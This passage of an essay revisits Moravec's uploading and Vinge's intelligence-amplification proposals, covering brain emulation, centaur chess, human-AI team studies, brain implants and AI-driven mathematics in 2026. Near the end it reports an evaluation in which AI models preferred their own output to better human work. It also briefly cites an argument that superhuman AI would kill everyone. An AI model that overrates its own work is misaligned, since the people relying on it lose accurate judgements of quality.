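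*Mind Children* also describes a gentler route, in a passage that Leithauser (1989) quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review. Surgeons would connect a computer to the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. The computer would monitor the traffic, learn to model the person's thinking, and then begin inserting its own messages, giving the person new knowledge and skills. As the brain aged, the computer would take over its functions. In *Souls in Silicon*, Pohl and Moravec (1993) imagined making the connection with a fine comb of a hundred thousand tines, in an operation that would take about eight hours and leave the fibers intact.

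This version begins as intelligence amplification and ends as uploading, with no obvious boundary between them. It might suit someone who wanted Vinge's kind of enhancement first and could wait for uploading. Its weakness is that the computer has to infer a whole mind from the signals that pass between the two halves of the brain. Moravec went further and suggested a wearable computer that would observe its owner for years and, after the owner's death, take over that person's life in a robot body.

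Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which does so by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. Moravec's wearable mimic would have the same problem. Monitoring the corpus callosum would provide much more data, but perhaps still not enough.

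### Whether the person survives

Moravec knew that many readers would regard even a perfect upload as someone else. He called their view body identity, the idea that a person is the particular matter of a human body, so destroying the matter kills the person. He proposed pattern identity instead, which defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body and dismisses the rest as "mere jelly." On this view, the person survives as long as the pattern and process continue.

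Moravec illustrated this with an imaginary matter transmitter that takes a traveler apart and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. On the body view this kills the traveler, but Moravec held that the traveler arrives safely. In his account, if two receivers pick up the signal, both duplicates are the traveler at first and gradually become two people as their experiences diverge. Destroying one immediately would be no loss, because the other could still do everything the traveler might have done, but destroying one after a year would be murder.

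It follows that the layer-by-layer surgery is unnecessary. Moravec accepted this and said that scanning the whole brain at once would work just as well, with the old body left over to "please dispose of properly." But suppose the person in the old body wakes up a minute after the scan. By Moravec's reasoning, killing that person would lose only a minute of experience. Most people in that position would object strongly. Moravec thought such fears were left over from evolution at a time when each person had only one copy. Yet evolution also gave people the wish to go on living, which makes uploading attractive, so the fear's origin does not by itself show that it is mistaken.

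Penrose objected to the gradual version. He argued that a volunteer could easily fail to notice when a small part of the brain stopped working, and that as more tissue was lost, less of the person would be left to notice anything. In his view, the volunteer's awareness would fade away, no matter what the computer could do afterwards.

The button does not rule this out, because if the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no change, whether or not some awareness has gone. A defender of Moravec could reply that it would be very odd for someone to think normally and yet be completely wrong about their own fading experience. This is reasonable, but it relies on what seems plausible, and nothing the surgeon measures could confirm it.

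Penrose believed that the brain does something no ordinary computer can reproduce. If so, the surgeon should fail to match the first important piece of tissue, and the operation could stop with the patient unharmed. The philosopher John Searle thought a computer could in principle reproduce everything the brain does without being conscious. In that case, the operation would pass every check but end the patient's consciousness. Penrose complained that Moravec had not addressed this possibility. Moravec returned to his disagreement with Penrose in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a review of Penrose's later book *Shadows of the Mind*.

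Another problem with the button is that the patient presses it only for moments. Scientists understand fairly well how neurons respond to signals over milliseconds, but they know much less about how the connections between neurons change over hours and days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for those changes would remain recognizable but learn and feel differently, somewhat like a person after long drug use. Such an emulation could pass Moravec's test in the operating room but become a different person within a month.

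In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) objected to separating the mind from the body, arguing that thought depends on the particular body that does it. She traced the idea that the two can be separated to the founders of information theory, who had defined information without reference to whatever carries it. That definition made it easy to imagine a mind moving from one carrier to another without loss. A post on the Extropians' mailing list dismissed the book as a sign of how poorly some people understood these issues, but did little to answer her argument.

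Hayles's history doesn't refute Moravec, since someone could accept the surgery without ever having heard of information theory. Her point about the body is harder to dismiss, and Moravec had conceded part of it several years earlier. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) observed that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and concluded that an upload would need at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. That answers some of Hayles's objection, but maintaining the illusion would take a lot of computing power.

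### Uploads in competition with AI

*Pigs in Cyberspace* appeared in *Extropy* in March 1993, the same month Vinge spoke in Ohio. In it, Moravec imagined that machines had converted most of the inhabited universe into a computer network, where uploads and AIs sold their work to pay for memory and computing time. Any that could not earn enough would shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

Moravec expected uploads to do badly. He estimated that a human brain would take up less than 10¹⁵ bits, but that a simulated body and surroundings would take a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could do without most of that simulation. An upload would also have to turn everything it dealt with into something a human could recognize, perhaps showing data as books and other programs as animals, and then turn it back into abstractions. An AI could work with the data directly.

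Uploads would therefore be under pressure to economize. They might first drop the simulated body, along with the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and keep only the sensory details they noticed. Then they might buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their innermost mental processes. The resulting mind might be wonderful, Moravec wrote, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human."

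The thousandfold speed-up wouldn't help people keep up, because an AI could run on the same fast hardware. Current estimates suggest uploads would be at a further disadvantage, at least initially. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a single emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips because of the memory required. On the forecast it uses, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people.

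The argument assumes that uploads have to earn their living. Moravec didn't assume this for biological humans. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposed taxing robot-run industries and lowering the retirement age until it reached birth, despite what he called his free-market reflexes. A society could also give uploads a pension, which would let them keep their simulated bodies. But in *After Life* he had recommended uploading to people who wanted to be full players in the new world, and uploads living on pensions wouldn't be full players.

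Even without competition, Moravec did not expect individuals to last. Uploads would keep exchanging their own memories and skills for better ones, until each remembered mostly other people's experiences. Larger, communal minds would replace the separate self, much as Vinge feared. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec concluded that it "makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with uploaded people. Hanson, who recommended a version of the essay to the Extropians in 2000, especially liked this part. But Moravec's conclusion removes much of the reason for having the operation. Someone who wants to see the next thousand years may still want it, but it will not preserve humanity permanently.

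### Brain emulation today

Moravec's surgeon reads a living brain, which nobody can do in anything like the necessary detail. Seeing individual connections between neurons requires a resolution of about 15 nanometers, but the best optical methods for living brains have a resolution of about 1,000 nanometers and reach only a millimeter deep. The surgeon could get around the depth limit by removing each layer in turn, but the picture would still be more than sixty times too coarse.

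Researchers map brains after death by preserving the tissue chemically, slicing it and imaging the slices. This is closer to Moravec's scan of the whole brain at once than to his gradual operation, so anyone who hopes to survive this process has to rely entirely on pattern identity.

Brain mapping has improved a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete maps of adult fruit fly brains. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mammal brains remain much harder to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the map would add $7–21 billion. AI is now quickly reducing that correction work.

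A map also doesn't show how the neurons behave. No one has yet recorded the individual pulses of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a worm with about 300 neurons, and it reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that human-level AI will almost certainly come first, and that even with its help an emulation would probably take at least another year.

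Moravec expected this order, with machines arriving before people can join them. Some people would prefer not to speed up the joining. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an uploaded human might amount to a mostly well-aligned AI, but warns that such a person would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity.

Moravec's welcome of machine successors still has prominent supporters. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed humanity, and that people could choose whether to be proud of the machines as their offspring or horrified by them. In the same year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone and care about nothing that people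 value. If they are right, the machines would not be descendants in any sense Moravec could have welcomed.

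## What became of the projects Vinge proposed?

Moravec's surgery remains far out of reach, but Vinge's 1993 paper listed projects that researchers could start at once. An ordinary computer science department could attempt most of them: human-computer teams for chess, art and hard optimization problems; decision software that both gives and takes guidance; networks that make groups work better; and computers that people can use away from a desk. The rest involved biology, from artificial limbs to electrodes in animal embryos.

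The portable computer is the clearest success, since billions of people now carry a phone with internet access. Vinge expected this because companies already had good commercial reasons to build one. The human-computer teams are harder to judge, because a team can do better than its human member alone and still do worse than its computer alone.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, use separate measures for the two comparisons:

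- Augmentation = team's performance − person's performance alone
- Synergy = team's performance − performance of the person or the machine alone, whichever is better

A beginner who copies a strong engine's moves gets a great deal of augmentation but no synergy. Vinge's definition of IA requires only augmentation, but the human and machine together also need synergy if IA is to be a separate route to superhuman intelligence rather than just a way to share in the machine's.

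### Chess

In 1993 chess programs could beat almost all human players. Vinge asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better." He wanted some tournaments to admit human-computer teams, because he thought this would help research on intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers had helped AI.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, tried the idea in León, Spain, in 1998 under the name Advanced Chess. He and Veselin Topalov each had a computer beside them, and according to ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* they drew the match 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. He later wrote that the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The computers therefore seem to have helped the weaker player more. But no engine played alone in León, so the match could not show that a player with a computer was stronger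 than the computer alone.

The freestyle tournaments that began online in 2005 were a better test, because they admitted people, engines and any combination of the two. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. They ran four commercial engines on three ordinary computers and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster who had his own computers and a strong human colleague. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals.

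Some people suspected that a top grandmaster was secretly helping the amateurs. Kasparov denied that it was him and pointed out that the rules would have allowed it anyway. He concluded in a 2010 essay that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" (quoted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*). This became a popular argument for human-AI teams in general. But a four-game final is a very small sample, and even strong favorites often lose short matches.

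In a later tournament, in 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing without human help, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the final. Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich won the tournament with his wife Iweta, an international master. Rajlich wrote Rybka, then the world's strongest chess engine, so he probably contributed more as an engine expert than as a chess player.

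For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer engine to evaluate the moves in 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. These results suggest that people probably did add something in those years, though the advantage was not overwhelming.

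Since then, engines have become far stronger. The best place to look for a remaining human contribution is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) described how he won the 32nd world championship. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards needed a margin of only two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

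Edwards could still point to older games in which he had seen further than the engines. In one, the engines recommended castling and keeping an extra pawn, which led to a drawn endgame. He moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The newer engines, which use neural networks, left him much less room to improve on their play. In the world final he maneuvered for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a single pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw, so he tried something else but still drew.

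The next final, which ended in August 2025, was even closer. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player died suddenly. Ten people shared the title. The draws don't quite prove that the humans were useless, since perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, which even a very helpful partner could not improve on. But if any of the finalists still improved on their engines' play, it was not enough to win a game.

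Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is much better at choosing moves, human intervention is far more likely to spoil a choice than improve it. People may still be useful in other ways, for example by choosing and configuring the engines. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built simulated teams from a strong engine and a program that imitates human players, and found a lot of potential for synergy. The hard part is knowing whose move to trust. Shoresh trained a network without chess expertise to decide this, and it did better than the expert. So a weaker partner can help a stronger one, but the person managing the team might be replaceable too.

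Chess engines can also teach people. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on their own. The sample is tiny, but few other kinds of IA improve what people can do without the machine.

### Other kinds of team

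In avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that it is hard to generalize from chess to all human work. The writer Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalized from chess in the same way when the results favored people. Both have a point. Few jobs have the fixed rules and clear winner that chess has.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a broader test in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combining 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Pairs tended to beat the better performer when that was the person and to fall short when it was the AI. They also fell short on average in decision-making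 tasks. They did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, although far fewer experiments had studied those.

These results fit two of Vinge's other projects well. He hoped for a closer partnership between people and computers in art, which is a creative task. He also complained that decision software behaved too much like an oracle and should take more guidance from its user. Many of the decision experiments used the kind of software he disliked, which gave a recommendation for the person to accept or reject.

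Chatbots do take guidance, but people can have trouble using them through conversation. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Chatbot users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the answer. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

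The effect of AI tools on programming is harder to judge because the tools change so fast. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI, which biased the results. Their reluctance suggests the tools had improved, but the first trial is a reason not to rely on developers' own impressions.

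Vinge's proposal for optimization has followed much the same course as chess. He suggested displays that would let people use their intuition on hill-climbing problems, in which a program looks for the best solution by making small improvements. Foldit, an online game released in 2008, did this for protein folding. In 2011 its players produced a model that let scientists determine the structure of a viral enzyme after more than a decade of failed attempts. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict most protein structures accurately without human players.

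### The internet

Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else." He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and believed that computer systems would collapse under their own complexity if the people who maintained them couldn't get help there. The internet has not "woken up" as a superhuman intelligence, but it has let strangers write Wikipedia and much of the world's open-source software together. There is also some evidence that it can make a group more capable than its members. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an online chess game against Garry Kasparov and lasted 62 moves before losing. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a difficult theorem in combinatorics. Within 37 days, 27 people had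 posted about 800 comments and essentially found one. But a few strong contributors did much of the work in both cases, and successful collaborations attract more attention than failed ones. These cases show what a well-organized group can do online, but not that the internet has made humanity more intelligent overall.

### Direct links to the brain

Vinge wrote that even a slow link into the brain, at 100 bits per second, would greatly help stroke victims who would otherwise have to choose from menus.

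By 2025 brain-computer interfaces had let several paralyzed people communicate at useful speeds. In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues describe their work with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. Electrodes on the surface of her brain picked up her attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into a synthetic voice at about 47 words per minute, from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control*, Nicholas Card and colleagues describe a man paralyzed by ALS who used his implant at home for nearly two years. He averaged 56 words per minute, and in formal tests the system got over 99 percent of words right.

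The number of bits these speeds represent depends on whether one counts storage or new information. Computers commonly store each character as 8 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit of new information on average. The table uses six characters per word, including the space, and ignores errors.

| Speaker | Words per minute | Bits per second at 8 bits per character | Bits per second at 1 bit per character |
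|---|---|---|---|
| Woman after a stroke | 47 | 38 | 4.7 |
| Man with ALS | 56 | 45 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 120 | 15 |

If Vinge was thinking of stored text, his 100 bits per second would be 125 words per minute, and the man with ALS reached almost half that speed. If he meant new information, it would be 1,000 words per minute, which nobody can speak. The first reading seems more likely, since he wanted to help people who were choosing from menus. If so, he was right about the benefit, and people got much of it at less than half the speed.

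But restoring speech only brings someone closer to the ordinary human level. It is much less clear whether a wider link could take a healthy person beyond it. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, discusses an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second across tasks as different as typing and memorizing. They counted only information that changes the result of the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

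If that is also roughly how fast people can decide what to do next, more electrodes will soon stop helping. A link could save the time it takes to move the fingers or mouth, and it could make fewer mistakes, but it could not send decisions the person has not yet made. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of electrodes might be about as fast as making a phone call.

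Jiang adds that recording more of the brain does not necessarily reveal more of what a person wants to say. Electrodes can pick up words that someone is considering, reading silently or holding back, so the user has to spend time confirming which ones to send. But Jiang admits that the 10-bit estimate comes from people using their ordinary bodies, so a faster internal stream of thought might exist, though nobody has measured one.

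Vinge also thought that plugging into the optic nerve might provide about 1 megabit per second of input, 100,000 times the rate that Zheng and Meister found in behavior. But a computer can already send information through healthy eyes by showing it on a screen. A second connection would help only if people needed more incoming data, and mostly they need more time to think about what they already receive.

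For people who have lost their sight, even a very narrow connection is valuable. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 on a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels that surgeons place under the damaged retina. After a year, 26 of the 32 people they tested could see meaningfully better. The chip stimulates surviving retinal cells, which pass signals to the brain as usual, so it avoids much of the detailed wiring that Vinge expected to be the main obstacle.

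### Electrodes in embryos

Vinge wrote that just sticking a grid of receivers into the brain "certainly won't" give it a fast new channel. He thought the grid might work if it were there while the brain was forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain implantation of soft bioelectronics via embryonic development*, did something very like the first half of this proposal. A vertebrate's brain starts as a flat sheet of cells that folds into a tube. They laid a soft mesh of electrodes on the sheet in frog embryos just before it folded, and the growing tissue carried the mesh inside. The timing was critical because a mesh they added one stage later stayed on the surface. The mesh also had to be soft. Their first one had a common plastic coating that cut through the embryo, so they developed a rubbery coating more than 10,000 times softer.

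In frogs, they recorded slow waves across the whole brain, then more local activity, and eventually the firing of single neurons. They then put a mesh with 32 electrodes into embryos of the axolotl, a salamander that can regrow lost limbs, and followed 20 neurons for five days. When the researchers cut off the axolotls' tails and used the electrodes to stimulate their brains, the tails grew back faster at first, but the unstimulated animals had nearly caught up by the fourth day.

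This supports Vinge's idea about when to implant the electrodes, but not yet his hopes for what they would do. He thought that linking developing brains to simulated neural structures might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities." Sheng and colleagues connected the embryos to recording equipment and simple stimulation. They wanted the frog tadpoles to behave normally, and found no difference from normal tadpoles in tests of color preference, avoidance of moving dots and swimming along the edges of the container. The work has a medical purpose. In Harvard SEAS's *Cyborg tadpoles with soft, flexible neural implants*, Jia Liu, who led it, said that conditions such as autism and schizophrenia may begin early in development, when nobody can currently measure the activity of neurons.

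*Growth-adaptive spring electronics* (Lee, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports that the embryo method is challenging to apply to mammals. The researchers instead implanted tiny springs carrying electrodes in the brains of six-day-old rats. The springs stretched as the brains grew, and the researchers recorded from the age of 10 days to 45. But the rats' brains had already formed most of their basic structure before implantation, so this approach gives up part of what made Vinge's proposal attractive.

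### The two routes in late 2026

None of the brain links has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. The strongest examples of IA in 2026 are people who direct AI systems through an ordinary screen. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but putting it into a form that a computer could check completely was an enormous task. One person could not have done it in 11 days without the agents, so it counts as IA by Vinge's broad definition.

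It is much less clear how much the researcher added to the agents. To measure synergy, someone would have to run the same agents without a person in charge. The closest comparison is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the problems and published the results, but nobody guided the model's work on most of them. The two projects can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's was a large collection of separate problems rather than a single very long job. Still, the manuscripts show that a model can now produce new mathematics with very little human help.

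Vinge had a different order of events in mind when he called IA the easier route. He expected advances in AI to be useful for IA, but here they supplied nearly all of the gain. The person at the screen has much the same brain and typing speed as in 1993, and has become more capable because the machine has improved.

Human judgment still matters in work that is harder to check than a proof. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stay with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A person who is good at revising, picking out what matters and judging quality should still be able to improve on what the models produce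 alone, as the freestyle players probably did in 2005.
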